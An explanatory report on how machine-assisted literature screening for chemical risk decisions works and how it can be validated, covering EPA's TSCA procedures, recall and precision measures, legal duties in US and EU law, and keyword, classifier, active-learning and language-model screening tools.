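# Validating Machine-Assisted Literature Screening for Chemical Safety Decisions

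## How literature is screened for a chemical risk decision

Chemical risk assessment estimates how likely a substance is to harm people or wildlife at the amounts they encounter. Regulators use it to set exposure limits, restrict uses and decide whether a product can stay on the market. Most of the evidence comes from existing studies, such as animal experiments, surveys of exposed workers and measurements in air or water, so an assessment starts with a literature search. For a common industrial chemical, the search returns thousands of database records, each usually a title with an abstract, and often only a few per cent are useful.

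Screening means sorting the records from a literature search into ones to keep and ones to discard. It is one step of a systematic review, in which reviewers find, select and appraise studies using a method set out beforehand in a written protocol. The approach comes from clinical medicine. Environmental agencies adapted it mostly during the 2010s, according to *Evaluation of the TSCA Systematic Review Approach* (2021), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Software now does part of the sorting, and reviewers may never read a relevant study that it discards.

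### Who screens, and for which decisions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluates industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to decide whether each one presents an unreasonable risk. Under separate pesticide law, it decides which pesticides companies may sell. For these decisions, manufacturers supply the core toxicity tests, and agency staff add what they find in the open literature. In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses pesticide ingredients, food additives and contaminants, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) deals with industrial chemicals and biocides.

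Companies do much of the literature screening in Europe. A firm seeking approval for a pesticide ingredient searches the recent peer-reviewed literature and submits the results in its dossier, and a firm registering an industrial chemical also gathers the available data. The person running a screening tool may therefore work for the regulator, a contractor or the product's maker. When the maker does the screening, the regulator depends on the maker's account of what it discarded.

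### From a chemical's name to five studies

1,1,2-Trichloroethane is a solvent that manufacturers also use to make plastics and petrochemicals. In a draft risk evaluation, EPA (2026) proposed that it presents an unreasonable risk to workers. In its announcement, EPA said it had found no such risk to consumers, the general population or the environment, and invited public comment for 60 days. The agency also published many of its screening counts, so a reader can trace the process from the chemical's name to a proposed limit.

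The search uses only the chemical's names. Because no health terms narrow it, one search can serve toxicologists, chemists and exposure specialists. EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane* (2026) lists 17 terms, including the registry number 79-00-5, the trade name Chlorothene and the misspelling "Tricloroethane". Several terms belong to 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a different molecule made of the same atoms. EPA included them on purpose because hazard data on that chemical might help. Searches of ProQuest, PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science returned 6,955 references in September 2019 and another 1,276 in April 2025, for a total of 8,231.

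Databases overlap, so EPA staff next remove duplicates. EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol Supporting TSCA Risk Evaluations for Chemical Substances* (2021) describes the general procedure, which the agency still followed in 2026. Staff load the results into a reference database called HERO, which compares identifiers such as the DOI, the combination of title, year and first author, and the journal, volume and page numbers. Some duplicates get through because two databases indexed the same article differently, and staff merge those by hand when they find them. A keyword filter then sorts the references by discipline. In the 2025 update, 369 of the 1,276 new references went to the people screening for health and environmental hazards.

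In title and abstract screening, people compare each record with written criteria and mark it as meeting them, not meeting them or unclear. Unclear records go forward to full-text screening, where screeners read the whole paper against the criteria. EPA sent five of the 369 records to full-text screening, and none passed. A paper can also drop out at this stage because nobody can find a copy, and EPA counts these cases separately under "PDF not available".

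In the appraisal step that follows, one reviewer rates the quality of each remaining study and, as EPA describes the 2021 procedure, a second reviewer checks the rating. These ratings can affect which studies the agency uses to set a dose. A 2006 DuPont reproduction study gave rats the solvent in their drinking water. EPA rated it uninformative for setting a dose because animals in such studies drank less than expected and the solvent is volatile, so the amount they swallowed was uncertain. It was also the most sensitive long-term study of effects other than cancer. Without a usable long-term study, the agency extrapolated from experiments of about three months and added a tenfold uncertainty factor to account for their shorter duration.

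In the last step, integration, assessors weigh human, animal and mechanistic evidence together and decide which harms the chemical probably causes. For each route and duration of exposure, they pick a study and take from it a point of departure, the dose from which they calculate a safe exposure. All the points of departure in EPA's draft come from five studies: the US National Cancer Institute's 1978 mouse cancer study, Sanders and colleagues' 1985 study of immune effects in mice, and three rat studies that the laboratory WIL Research produced between 2001 and 2004. For long-term inhalation, the agency started from 4.05 parts per million (ppm) in rats, converted this to 0.11 ppm for a person breathing the vapour continuously, and set a total uncertainty factor of 300. AIHA (2026), the US association of occupational hygienists, reported that the draft limit for an eight-hour working day is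 0.001 ppm.

### The PECO statement and the two screeners

The screening criteria are written as a PECO statement, which specifies the population, exposure, comparator and outcome that a study must have. Reviewers of medical treatments use a near-identical PICO statement, which replaces the exposure with an intervention.

For example, the rat inhalation study that WIL Research completed in 2002 passes because it matches all four elements of the statement. The population was rats, one of the species that EPA accepts as a model for human health. The exposure was 1,1,2-trichloroethane alone, at 15, 40 or 100 ppm, for six hours a day, five days a week, over 13 weeks. The comparator was a group of rats at 0 ppm. The outcome was damage to the part of the nasal lining that detects smells. All ten male rats at the highest concentration had cysts or similar changes in this lining, compared with one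 in ten unexposed males.

Many studies narrowly miss the inclusion criteria. A mutation test in bacteria has the wrong population, and a study of a solvent mixture fails on exposure unless one group received the chemical by itself. Screeners tag these studies as supplemental, so they stay available but don't go through the main review. If an animal study's abstract only implies a control group, screeners mark the record as unclear, and it fails full-text screening if the paper doesn't describe one.

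The criteria can also change between searches. For the 2025 update, EPA narrowed the outcomes for laboratory animals to effects on the skin and on reproduction. Studies of other outcomes received the tag "Meets original PECO criteria but does not fill a critical data gap". Taken literally, that rule would have put a new study identical to the 2002 rat study under this tag, so the count of zero new studies is a poor measure of how much new toxicology had appeared since 2019. The change also complicates software validation, because a study's relevance depends on the criteria in force when it is screened. A tool trained on the 2019 decisions would have been applying outdated criteria in 2025.

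Two people usually screen each record independently. EPA first has all screeners work through the same trial batch and discuss where they differed. It then assigns every record to a pair, who settle disagreements by discussion or bring in a third person or specialist. Using two screeners is meant to limit personal judgement and catch slips. If each screener overlooked one relevant record in ten and their errors were unrelated, both would overlook the same record about once in a hundred. In practice their errors are related, since an abstract that leaves out the toxicity result misleads both readers. A pair of human screeners can still miss many relevant results, especially when one publication contains several experiments, as Malcolm Macleod of the University of Edinburgh noted at the workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence Tools and Open Data Practices for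 EPA Chemical Hazard Assessments* (2022).

### Where software enters

Software can filter records before anyone screens them, rank them while people screen, or decide in place of a person. Safety depends on which records nobody reads, and those differ a good deal among the three uses.

A filter removes records before the screeners start. EPA uses a program called SWIFT-Review to look for hazard terms in the title, abstract and keywords, and a record without any of them never reaches a hazard screener. EPA has since audited this step by reading such records for several chemicals. For studies of workplace exposure, it uses a trained classifier and passes on only the records that score above the 80th percentile. In the 2025 update for 1,1,2-trichloroethane, this left 258 of 1,276 records. A ranking tool such as SWIFT-Active Screener reorders the unread records as people make their decisions,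 so those ranked lowest when people stop are never read. EPA's rule is to screen 95% of the references that the software predicts to be relevant. A tool that makes the decision itself, such as a large language model with the PECO statement in its instructions, can leave every discarded record unread. However, the National Academies count one human screener plus one AI tool as independent duplicate review, and in that arrangement a person still sees every record.

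These tools also run one after another. A hazard study of 1,1,2-trichloroethane had to pass the keyword filter and then rank high enough for someone to screen it. The 95% in EPA's rule refers only to the papers that passed the filter.

### Four measures

Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant, and a tool keeps 100 of them.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
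| Kept | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Discarded | 2 | 898 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the tool keeps, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of kept records that are relevant, 18 of 100, or 18%. *Specificity* is the share of irrelevant records that the tool discards, 898 of 980, or about 92%. *Prevalence* is the share of all records that are relevant, 20 of 1,000, or 2%, and it does not depend on the tool. Poor precision wastes time, in this case on reading 82 irrelevant abstracts. When recall is poor, the tool discards relevant studies. The two it discarded in the table could be routine, or one of them could be the study on which the limit would have been based.

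Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when few records are relevant. The tool in the table makes 18 + 898 = 916 correct decisions, an accuracy of 91.6%. A tool that discards all 1,000 records is correct on the 980 irrelevant ones and wrong on the 20 relevant ones, so it has an accuracy of 98% and a specificity of 100%, but a recall of zero. Its accuracy is higher because, at a prevalence of 2%, accuracy mostly reflects how many irrelevant records there were to discard.

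The 2% is realistic. In the 2025 update for 1,1,2-trichloroethane, five of 369 hazard records (1.4%) went on to full-text screening. For trichloroethylene, another solvent, the National Academies counted 5,954 records at title and abstract screening and 180 at full text, about 3%, and more than half of those 180 were key studies already known from earlier assessments. The count of relevant records also depends on the screening stage. None of the five hazard records for 1,1,2-trichloroethane passed full-text screening, so recall measured against the final decisions is undefined (zero divided by zero). A tool that discarded all 369 records would have agreed perfectly with those decisions, but this agreement would not show whether it can recognise a relevant study.

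### Why chemical literature is harder to screen

A chemical review needs many kinds of study, whereas a drug review usually needs only one, a randomised trial in patients, which tends to be easy to recognise from its abstract. According to the National Academies' summary of the 2022 workshop, Andrew Rooney of the US National Toxicology Program named this breadth as a key challenge: a review may cover every health effect of a chemical and draw on human, animal, mechanistic and exposure studies together. An antibody assay in mice and a survey of factory workers may concern the same solvent but share little vocabulary beyond its name. A program that learns from the records people keep during screening therefore probably has to recognise several kinds of study at once, with few examples of each.

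The National Academies examined EPA's evaluations of trichloroethylene and 1-bromopropane and concluded that very broad PECO statements had also led to unclear and shifting rules about what to include. Under such rules, two careful screeners can disagree without either being wrong, and software trained on their decisions then learns from the disagreement as if it were valid data.

Chemicals are harder to identify by name than drugs, which normally have a generic name that trial reports use. An abstract that mentions only "trichloroethane" could concern either of two molecules, and Olwenn Martin of University College London told the same workshop that risk assessors can struggle to identify a chemical from its label in the literature. Another participant noted that reporting is fairly uniform for toxicity tests that follow official guidelines, but not in ordinary journal articles.

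Old records are also hard to screen because many have a thin abstract or none. The five studies behind the 1,1,2-trichloroethane draft date from 1978 to 2004. Among its sources on workplace exposure, EPA (2026) lists a 1988 Union Carbide document titled "Feasibility study on six chemicals with attachments and cover letter dated 081588". Neither a keyword filter nor a human screener could tell from the title which six chemicals it covers. Screening some old reports also requires knowledge that isn't in any abstract. EPA's search found two studies by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a company that had given the agency falsified data, and screeners excluded both because of their source.

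Much of the important evidence never appeared in a journal. Companies commission guideline tests from contract laboratories and send the reports to the regulator, sometimes because the regulator has ordered them to. WIL Research was one such laboratory, and its three studies supply every non-cancer inhalation value in the draft, as well as the short-term oral value. Testing a screening tool only on journal abstracts does not measure how it would handle reports like these.

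## What the law requires of the evidence

No American or European chemical statute sets a minimum recall for literature screening, and none mentions screening software. Anyone validating a tool has to work from broader duties that lawmakers wrote with human reviewers in mind. In the United States, most of these duties come from TSCA, which Congress overhauled in 2016, and from an EPA rule that defines some of the statute's terms.

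### TSCA and the rule that defines its terms

Section 26(h) of TSCA requires EPA to base scientific decisions on information and methods consistent with the best available science. Section 26(i) requires those decisions to follow the weight of the scientific evidence, and section 26(k) requires the agency to consider information that is reasonably available to it. Since section 26(h) covers procedures and methods as well as data, it presumably applies to a program that sorts the literature. It lists factors for EPA to consider, including whether a method is reasonable for its intended use, how completely the agency has documented it, how well the agency has characterised its uncertainty and how far anyone has independently verified it. A validation study can provide evidence on these factors fairly directly. For example, a test on drug trials is poor evidence that a tool can find rat studies,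 and a recall figure without a margin of error leaves the uncertainty uncharacterised. But EPA only has to consider the factors, so weakness on one is not automatically a violation.

EPA's regulations at 40 CFR 702.33 define the weight of the scientific evidence as a systematic review method that uses "a pre-established protocol to comprehensively, objectively, transparently, and consistently identify and evaluate" each stream of evidence, including the strengths, limitations and relevance of each study. EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol for 4,4′-(1-Methylethylidene)bis[2,6-dibromophenol] (TBBPA)* (2026), which covers a flame retardant, quotes the definition in full. Because the definition includes "identify", it covers searching and screening as well as the later appraisal.

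EPA has not turned these words into tests for software, but most of them imply fairly plain requirements. For the protocol to be pre-established, EPA has to fix the tool's version, instructions and cut-off before anyone sees which studies it discards. "Comprehensively" mainly requires high recall, and because the definition refers to each stream of evidence, recall has to be measured for each stream as well as overall. Suppose that 90 of 100 relevant papers are animal studies and ten are studies of people, and the tool misses five papers, all of them about people. Its overall recall is 95%, but it has missed half the human studies. Consistency is a particular worry with large language models, which can judge the same abstract differently on two runs. Transparency means that an outsider can trace why a record was excluded. Objectivity is probably the hardest to test. A tool that tended to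 miss studies reporting no effect would bias the assessment even if it missed few studies in total, and to detect that bias someone has to read the missed papers as well as count them.

The definition also gives EPA some discretion. It calls for a method "applied in a manner suited to the nature of the evidence or decision", which could justify a simple filter for boiling points and two human readers for cancer studies. *The Use of Systematic Review in EPA's Toxic Substances Control Act* (National Academies, 2021) observes that the wording alone may not require a systematic review.

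Under the same regulations, reasonably available information is what EPA possesses or can reasonably obtain and synthesise, considering the deadlines for the evaluation. The copy of the definition in J. J. Keller's *702.33 Definitions* also includes information that EPA can reasonably "generate", which would matter for a new test but not for a paper already in a database. The most natural reading is that the deadlines limit how far EPA must go to find and synthesise new material. They are a weaker excuse for ignoring a record already in HERO, because EPA possesses at least its title and any abstract. EPA could reply that it possesses only the record and would still have to obtain and read the paper in time, and the text allows either reading.

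Both the rule and the statute may change. EPA first issued the rule as *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Amended Toxic Substances Control Act* (2017) and amended it in *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). According to JD Supra's *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule* (2024), one aim of the amendments was to allow for future scientific advances without rewriting the rule each time. The definition of weight of evidence appears to have survived, since EPA was still quoting it from 702.33 in June 2026. EPA (2025) proposed further changes in September 2025, under the same title as the 2024 amendments. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the government's regulatory agenda listed July 2026 as the expected date for a final version. None seems to have appeared by early December, but anyone relying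 on the definition should check the current wording. Only Congress can change section 26. Committees in both chambers had drafted revisions to TSCA by mid-2026, but neither had introduced its draft.

### The 2021 verdict on EPA's process

EPA asked the National Academies whether its review process for TSCA, set out in guidance from 2018, was "comprehensive, workable, objective, and transparent". The Academies' committee found that the process met none of the four criteria. The committee also applied AMSTAR-2, a standard checklist for judging systematic reviews, to the hazard section of EPA's draft on trichloroethylene, which did badly on the vast majority of questions. It attributed this partly to EPA's decision to invent its own method and partly to the schedule Congress had imposed.

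Several of the faults concerned screening. EPA had not documented a protocol in advance, and it had scattered the details of its searches across many files. It told the committee that two people generally reviewed each item independently, but the committee could not tell how they settled disagreements. The National Academies wrote that EPA was using validated AI tools, and that these depend on precise criteria which all reviewers apply in the same way. But the committee had also found EPA's criteria too broad, and a tool that did well elsewhere with precise criteria may do worse with vague ones.

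In February 2021 EPA announced that it would stop using the approach the committee had reviewed, and in December it published the draft protocol that it still follows. Its outside science advisers commented on the draft in April 2022. EPA never issued a revised version. Instead it writes a protocol for each chemical that lists the departures from the 2021 draft, which is a real improvement in documentation. In the TBBPA protocol, EPA explains that it has dropped numerical scores for study quality, which the Academies had criticised, and has clarified terms that confused readers.

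It is still unclear, though, whether the TBBPA protocol meets the requirement to be pre-established. EPA released it in June 2026, the same month as the draft risk evaluation, so the public saw the screening criteria and the results together. The protocol contains updated criteria for a search carried out in 2025. EPA may well have fixed those criteria internally before anyone screened a record, and dated versions would prove it. Dated versions would likewise prove that a software cut-off was set before screening.

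### When a reference counts as considered

In the TBBPA protocol, EPA treats every reference that enters systematic review as "considered for use in the risk evaluation", whether or not it passes screening. This gives EPA a broad answer to the charge that it overlooks studies. It is reasonable to call a record "considered" when two people screened and rejected it, because they read the abstract and compared it with the criteria, and the record stays on file in case an assessor wants it later.

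It is much harder to say that EPA considered a record that the keyword filter removed before any hazard screener saw it. If that counts as consideration, a tool could discard all 369 hazard records for 1,1,2-trichloroethane unread and EPA would still have considered them. The word would no longer distinguish a sound process from a useless one. Perhaps EPA means that such a record never underwent systematic review. In that case the agency holds information that it has not considered, which is hard to reconcile with section 26(k). According to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition, the regulations also require hazard identification to include the strengths, limitations and uncertainties of the reasonably available information, and nobody can assess a paper's strengths without opening it.

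The hazard filter skips papers that name the chemical, and some of them may describe a toxic effect in words that are not on its list. EPA's best defense is probably that the filter is just a narrower search query, since a PubMed query also passes over millions of papers and nobody thinks the agency has to consider each of them. The comparison is only partly right, because a query for a chemical's names mostly skips papers about other things. EPA has since audited the filter to try to measure how often it misses papers that describe toxic effects. Without such a measurement, the agency has little basis for saying that it considered the papers the filter skipped.

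A court might not accept EPA's reading of the word. Business Law Today's *5th Circuit Establishes New Standard for EPA on Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* notes that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* limited judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judges would decide for themselves what it means to take information into consideration.

### How a court would treat a missed study

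A challenger can go to court as soon as EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, the challenger normally has to wait until the agency issues a rule restricting the chemical, which can take years. EPA finished its evaluation of methylene chloride, a solvent, in June 2020, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled on the resulting restrictions in September 2026. Judges may therefore read a screening tool's documentation six years after it was written.

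TSCA directs courts to set aside a rule that is not supported by substantial evidence in the record as a whole. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. Courts review most other US agency decisions under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, checking that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the substantial evidence test as more rigorous.

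That decision, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, concerned EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, which had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) quotes the court as finding "errors of law" and a lack of substantial evidence. The court threw out both the rule and the risk finding behind it. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports two of the court's grounds. EPA had reached a single conclusion for the chemical as a whole when the Act required one for each use, and it had assumed without adequate support that workers wear no protective equipment.

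Both grounds of the judgment bear on screening, though the case was not about it. If EPA must prove its case separately for each use, the evidence on a particular use may consist of one or two workplace studies, and a tool with excellent overall recall could miss both. Surveys of how often workers wear respirators also become legally important, and a tool trained to find toxicity or exposure measurements might rank them low. Validators would do well to check recall separately for uses with little evidence.

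A union or manufacturer that believes EPA's software discarded an important study would first need standing, the right to bring the case. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every petition against EPA's asbestos rule, from both industry and health groups, because no petitioner had established standing. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that petitioners must show an actual injury, traceable to the agency's conduct, that a favourable ruling would probably remedy. They must support this with specific facts, for example in sworn statements. A union would have to point to members exposed at levels that EPA's limit permits but the missed study suggests are harmful. A manufacturer would have to show that EPA would have relaxed a limit that costs it money if it had considered the study.

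The challenger would then have to show that the study was available when EPA made its decision. The best proof would be EPA's own search results. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA*, a drinking-water case, EPA could not reject the best available evidence on chloroform merely because later evidence might contradict it. By the same reasoning, a study that came out after the decision should not count against the agency. The study would also have to meet EPA's screening criteria, or the challenger would have to dispute the criteria themselves.

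A challenger is in a much stronger position if it sent EPA the study during the public comment period. Courts review the record the agency had before it and are reluctant to hear objections that nobody raised at the time. Once the study is in the record, *East Fork* helps the challenger, because on Bergeson's reading EPA cannot dismiss such information without robust justification. A low ranking from software would hardly qualify, because a judge could learn nothing from it about the study's quality.

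Finally, the omission has to matter, because courts disregard harmless errors. For 1,1,2-trichloroethane, that might not be very hard to show. A sound long-term inhalation study among the discarded papers could remove the tenfold uncertainty factor that EPA added because it lacked such a study, or it could show harm at a lower concentration. Either result would change the proposed limit. Another three-month study with similar results would probably change nothing.

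EPA can also lose in court for lack of evidence when it declines to regulate. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE in May 2026 (*Yurok Tribe v. EPA*) because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving several sources of exposure unregulated, including wastewater and recyclable articles.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agency may let software discard chemical studies unread. The nearest precedents come from lawsuits in which the parties exchange large numbers of documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York accepted the use of ranking software in such a lawsuit, under a protocol that included sampling the discarded documents. The precedent is encouraging for EPA but limited, because opposing parties in a lawsuit can challenge each other's searches as they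 go along, and no statute holds them to the best available science. The absence of rulings on chemical screening doesn't show that the tools work, since a challenger can object that EPA missed a study only if they know the study exists.

### Ten evaluations due by 31 December 2026

EPA is under a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, that required it to finish 11 risk evaluations in 2026. By the middle of the year it had completed one and had published drafts for only three of the ten due by 31 December, according to Beveridge & Diamond. 1,1,2-Trichloroethane is among the ten. EPA released the draft for ethylene dibromide on 19 August (Bergeson, 2026, *EPA Draft TSCA Risk Evaluation of Ethylene Dibromide*) and was still releasing drafts for two more chemicals in October (Bergeson, 2026, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*).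 It has asked the court for extensions on individual evaluations before and may do so again. Its authority to collect fees from manufacturers was due to lapse at the end of September unless Congress renewed it.

Deadline pressure makes software that spares staff from reading thousands of abstracts very attractive. EPA was already using these tools when the Academies reviewed its work, so the deadline did not introduce them. The greater danger may be that EPA skips checking the records the software discards. Reading a sample of them takes staff time and rarely turns up anything, so it is easy to cut in a hurried year.

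The deadline also gives EPA a legal argument, because the definition of reasonably available information takes deadlines into account. I don't expect that argument to be strong for these ten chemicals, though, because the deadlines it refers to are those in TSCA.

Those ran out in 2023, three and a half years after EPA designated the chemicals high-priority. The December date comes from a settlement over the delay.

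### European duties and European courts

In Europe, Article 8(5) of Regulation 1107/2009 requires pesticide companies to search the literature. The search must cover peer-reviewed papers from the ten years before submission on the side effects of the substance and its relevant metabolites on health, the environment and non-target species. A tool for this job therefore needs to work on recent abstracts. A search limited to those ten years would miss studies as old as the five behind the 1,1,2-trichloroethane draft. In the European system, such studies would have to come from earlier dossiers or a wider search.

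The article leaves EFSA to determine what literature counts, so EFSA's 2011 guidance, *Submission of Scientific Peer-Reviewed Open Literature*, carries unusual weight. It borrows from systematic review and is meant to stop applicants from picking favourable studies. The applicant first removes obviously irrelevant records based on titles and abstracts, then judges the rest on the full text. It has to list the studies it rejects at full text and give reasons, but for the first step it reports only how many records it removed. Software would most likely be used in that first step, so the regulator would not see which records were removed. Since 2021 EFSA has published the dossiers and asked the public whether other relevant studies exist, which is a partial safeguard because an outside scientist can point to a missing paper.

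REACH, the EU regulation on industrial chemicals, imposes a looser duty, with no ten-year window. A registration must contain all the relevant toxicological information available to the company, and Annex VI directs companies to gather existing test data and search the literature. The regulation does not prescribe a screening method, so a company has considerable freedom in how it uses software, but it remains responsible for what it leaves out.

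EU judges give regulators wide discretion on scientific questions and intervene mainly when there is a manifest error of assessment. But they check whether the regulator considered all the relevant factors, and regulators have lost cases for failing to do so. In 2017 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a hazard classification for coal-tar pitch because the European Commission had ignored how poorly the substance dissolves in water. In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens, finding that ECHA's experts had relied on a rat study without considering everything relevant to its reliability. The Court of Justice upheld that annulment in 2025.

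Those cases concerned how experts interpreted evidence they already had. *Blaise* (2019), a criminal case in France that raised questions about the EU's pesticide rules, is more relevant to missing studies. The Court of Justice held that authorities must take account of the most reliable data available and the most recent international research, and must not always give most weight to the applicant's own studies. An authority that accepts a company's machine-screened literature without any check on the discarded studies would be in a weak position under that ruling. But an environmental group that asks the Commission to review an approval must raise serious doubts about it, and to do so it would have to find the missing study and show why it matters.

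## How screening tools decide which studies to keep

A company or agency that has to defend leaving out a study needs to know why its software discarded it. A keyword filter discards a record because it contains none of the listed words, which is easy to explain. A large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, can give a reason for each decision, but that reason may not describe how the model made the decision. Other tools' decisions are harder to explain than a keyword filter's but easier than an LLM's, and reviewers often run several tools in a row.

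EPA staff and contractors did this when they surveyed the health studies on PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe* (Shirke, Radke and colleagues, 2026) reports how many references remained after each step.

| Step | References remaining |
|---|---|
| Database search, without duplicates | 152,205 |
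| Keyword filters for human, animal and cell studies | 48,238 |
| Trained classifier and chemical-name rules | 6,682 |
| People screening a ranked list | 3,012 |

Staff labelled a random sample of 600 references to train and check the classifier. Apart from this labelling, software alone reduced the set to 6,682 references, about 4% of the original. A second classifier later selected 1,192 of the unread references for people to screen.

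### Keyword filters and seeded classifiers

The filters in SWIFT-Review are long search strings, one for each type of evidence, that cover a record's subject headings as well as its text. In *SWIFT-Review*, Howard, Phillips and colleagues (2016) built the string for animal studies by shortening an existing list of species, dropping animals such as bison and pandas that matter little in environmental health. The string for cell studies combines subject headings with the names of particular cell lines. A filter can miss a relevant record that contains too little text. For example, a laboratory report called "Ninety-day inhalation study", with no abstract, mentions no species, so the animal filter could miss it.

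A filter always returns the same result for the same text, which makes it the easiest tool to validate. But databases sometimes revise a record's subject headings after the record first appears. A validator therefore needs the exported records, the search strings, and the list of fields searched.

A seeded classifier learns from examples instead of a word list. Staff supply positive seeds, which are records they know to be relevant, and negative seeds, which they know to be irrelevant. SWIFT-Review cuts each word to its stem, so that "inhaled" and "inhaling" count as one term, and then gives each term in a record a value:

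value = (times the term occurs in the record) × log₁₀(all records ÷ records containing the term)

In a pool of 10,000 records, a common word such as "exposure" might appear in 5,000 and a rare one such as "respirator" in ten. The logarithm is 0.3 for "exposure" and 3 for "respirator", so one mention of the rare word counts ten times as much. The program also groups words that often occur together into topics. It uses the seeds to fit a weight for every term and topic, adds up the weighted values for each unread record, and converts the total *s* into a probability of relevance, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and 2 gives 88%.

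These weights suit the review question the seeds came from. In a test set on bisphenol A and obesity, Howard and colleagues found that several dental topics counted heavily against a record, because the search had returned many papers about teeth (dentists use the chemical in sealants). In a review of dental patients' exposure, the same weights would rank the relevant papers lower.

EPA took its positive seeds for exposure studies from the first ten chemicals it evaluated under the amended TSCA. The EPA poster *Evidence Mapping for Engineering & Exposure* (Hou, Lopez and colleagues) reports 50 seeds for workplace exposure and industrial releases, and 483 for exposure of consumers, the public and the environment. One group of flame retardants supplied 378 of the 483, so the classifier may be much better at recognising papers about flame retardants in the environment than papers about a solvent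 in the home.

Staff chose the negative seeds by hand, looking for clearly irrelevant records. When they tested the second classifier on seeds held back from training, all the positive seeds scored 0.7 or higher and all the negative seeds scored 0.37 or lower. The scores separated the two groups completely, but the test included few if any borderline records, which are the ones a screening tool is most likely to get wrong.

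Staff used the workplace classifier to score the literature on five chemicals and found that the studies EPA had used generally ranked in the top fifth, which was the basis for the 80th-percentile cut-off. Four of those five chemicals had also supplied seeds, so the classifier was probably scoring some papers it was trained on. A percentile cut-off also keeps the same share of records however many are relevant. If 300 of 1,000 records were relevant, a tool that kept the top 200 could find at most two-thirds of them.

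Shirke and colleagues labelled 600 random references instead of hand-picking seeds. They trained their classifier on 500 and used the other 100 to find a cut-off that would capture 95% of the relevant ones. The project ended with 391 studies that met its PECO statement, equal to less than 1% of the 48,238 references that passed the filter, so a random 100 would contain about one such study and a few supplemental ones. A cut-off based on so few examples could easily miss its 95% target.

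Anyone validating a seeded classifier needs a full list of the seeds, the software version, settings such as the number of topics, and the cut-off. They also need to know which records the team used to choose the cut-off, because those records can't also serve as an independent test.

### Active learning

In active learning, the set of training examples grows as people screen. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* describes a cycle in which people screen some records, the program trains on their decisions, and it then picks the records they should read next. *Using Machine-Learning to Facilitate Data Extraction for Human Health Chemical Assessments*, a protocol by EPA staff for an assessment of 1,3-dinitrobenzene, describes the method as routine.

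Suppose a search on a solvent returns six records, and the program uses only the words in the table below. People have already kept record A and discarded record B. The program gives a word one point for each kept record that contains it and subtracts one for each discarded record that does. A record's score is the sum of its words' points.

| Record | Words | Relevant? | Score at start | After people keep C | After people keep D |
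|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | liver, rats, inhalation | Yes | Kept | | |
| B | groundwater, bacteria | No | Discarded | | |
| C | kidney, rats, inhalation | Yes | 2 | Kept | |
| D | kidney, factory, workers | Yes | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| E | antibodies, mice | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | groundwater, factory, workers | No | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Record C comes first because it shares "rats" and "inhalation" with A. Keeping C adds a point for "kidney", which moves D, a study of factory workers, up the ranking. Keeping D then adds points for "factory" and "workers", so F, a groundwater paper, moves above E, a relevant mouse study that shares no words with anything kept so far. If reviewers stop after reading F, they will miss E.

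Real tools use thousands of terms and better calculations. Abstrackr, a free program, uses a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates kept records from discarded ones. *Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst* reports that Abstrackr users can also enter words they think indicate relevance. ASReview, another free program, offers a choice of classifiers. *Addressing the challenges of reconstructing systematic reviews datasets* compared four of them in simulated reviews, each starting from one relevant and one irrelevant record chosen at random. SWIFT-Active Screener adds a running estimate of recall, and *What evidence exists on the impacts of human activities on biodiversity* planned to stop screening when that estimate reached 95%. DistillerSR, a commercial platform, can also re-rank records, although Shirke and colleagues used it mainly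 for a later round in which two people read every record.

The whole sequence of decisions affects which records are still unread when people stop. Two teams using the same software but different starting records could leave different studies unread. To reconstruct what happened, a validator needs a log of the starting records, the classifier and its settings, how often it was retrained, and every human decision in order. The log should also include the selection rule, because some programs pick records whose relevance is uncertain instead of those most likely to be relevant.

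The team must also record which kinds of studies it trained the program to find. In the PFAS project, people marked both core toxicity studies and supplemental material as "include" during training, so the 95% target applied to the two groups together. Because supplemental studies outnumbered core ones, the program could have met the target while missing considerably more than 5% of the core studies.

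### Language models as screeners

An LLM screener can start without any human decisions, because reviewers write the criteria into its instructions (the prompt). *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) used a simple prompt on two software-engineering reviews. The prompt told the model to act as a researcher and gave it one of two criteria, along with a paper's title, abstract and keywords. The model had to answer with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The study kept a paper only if it scored at least 5 on both criteria.

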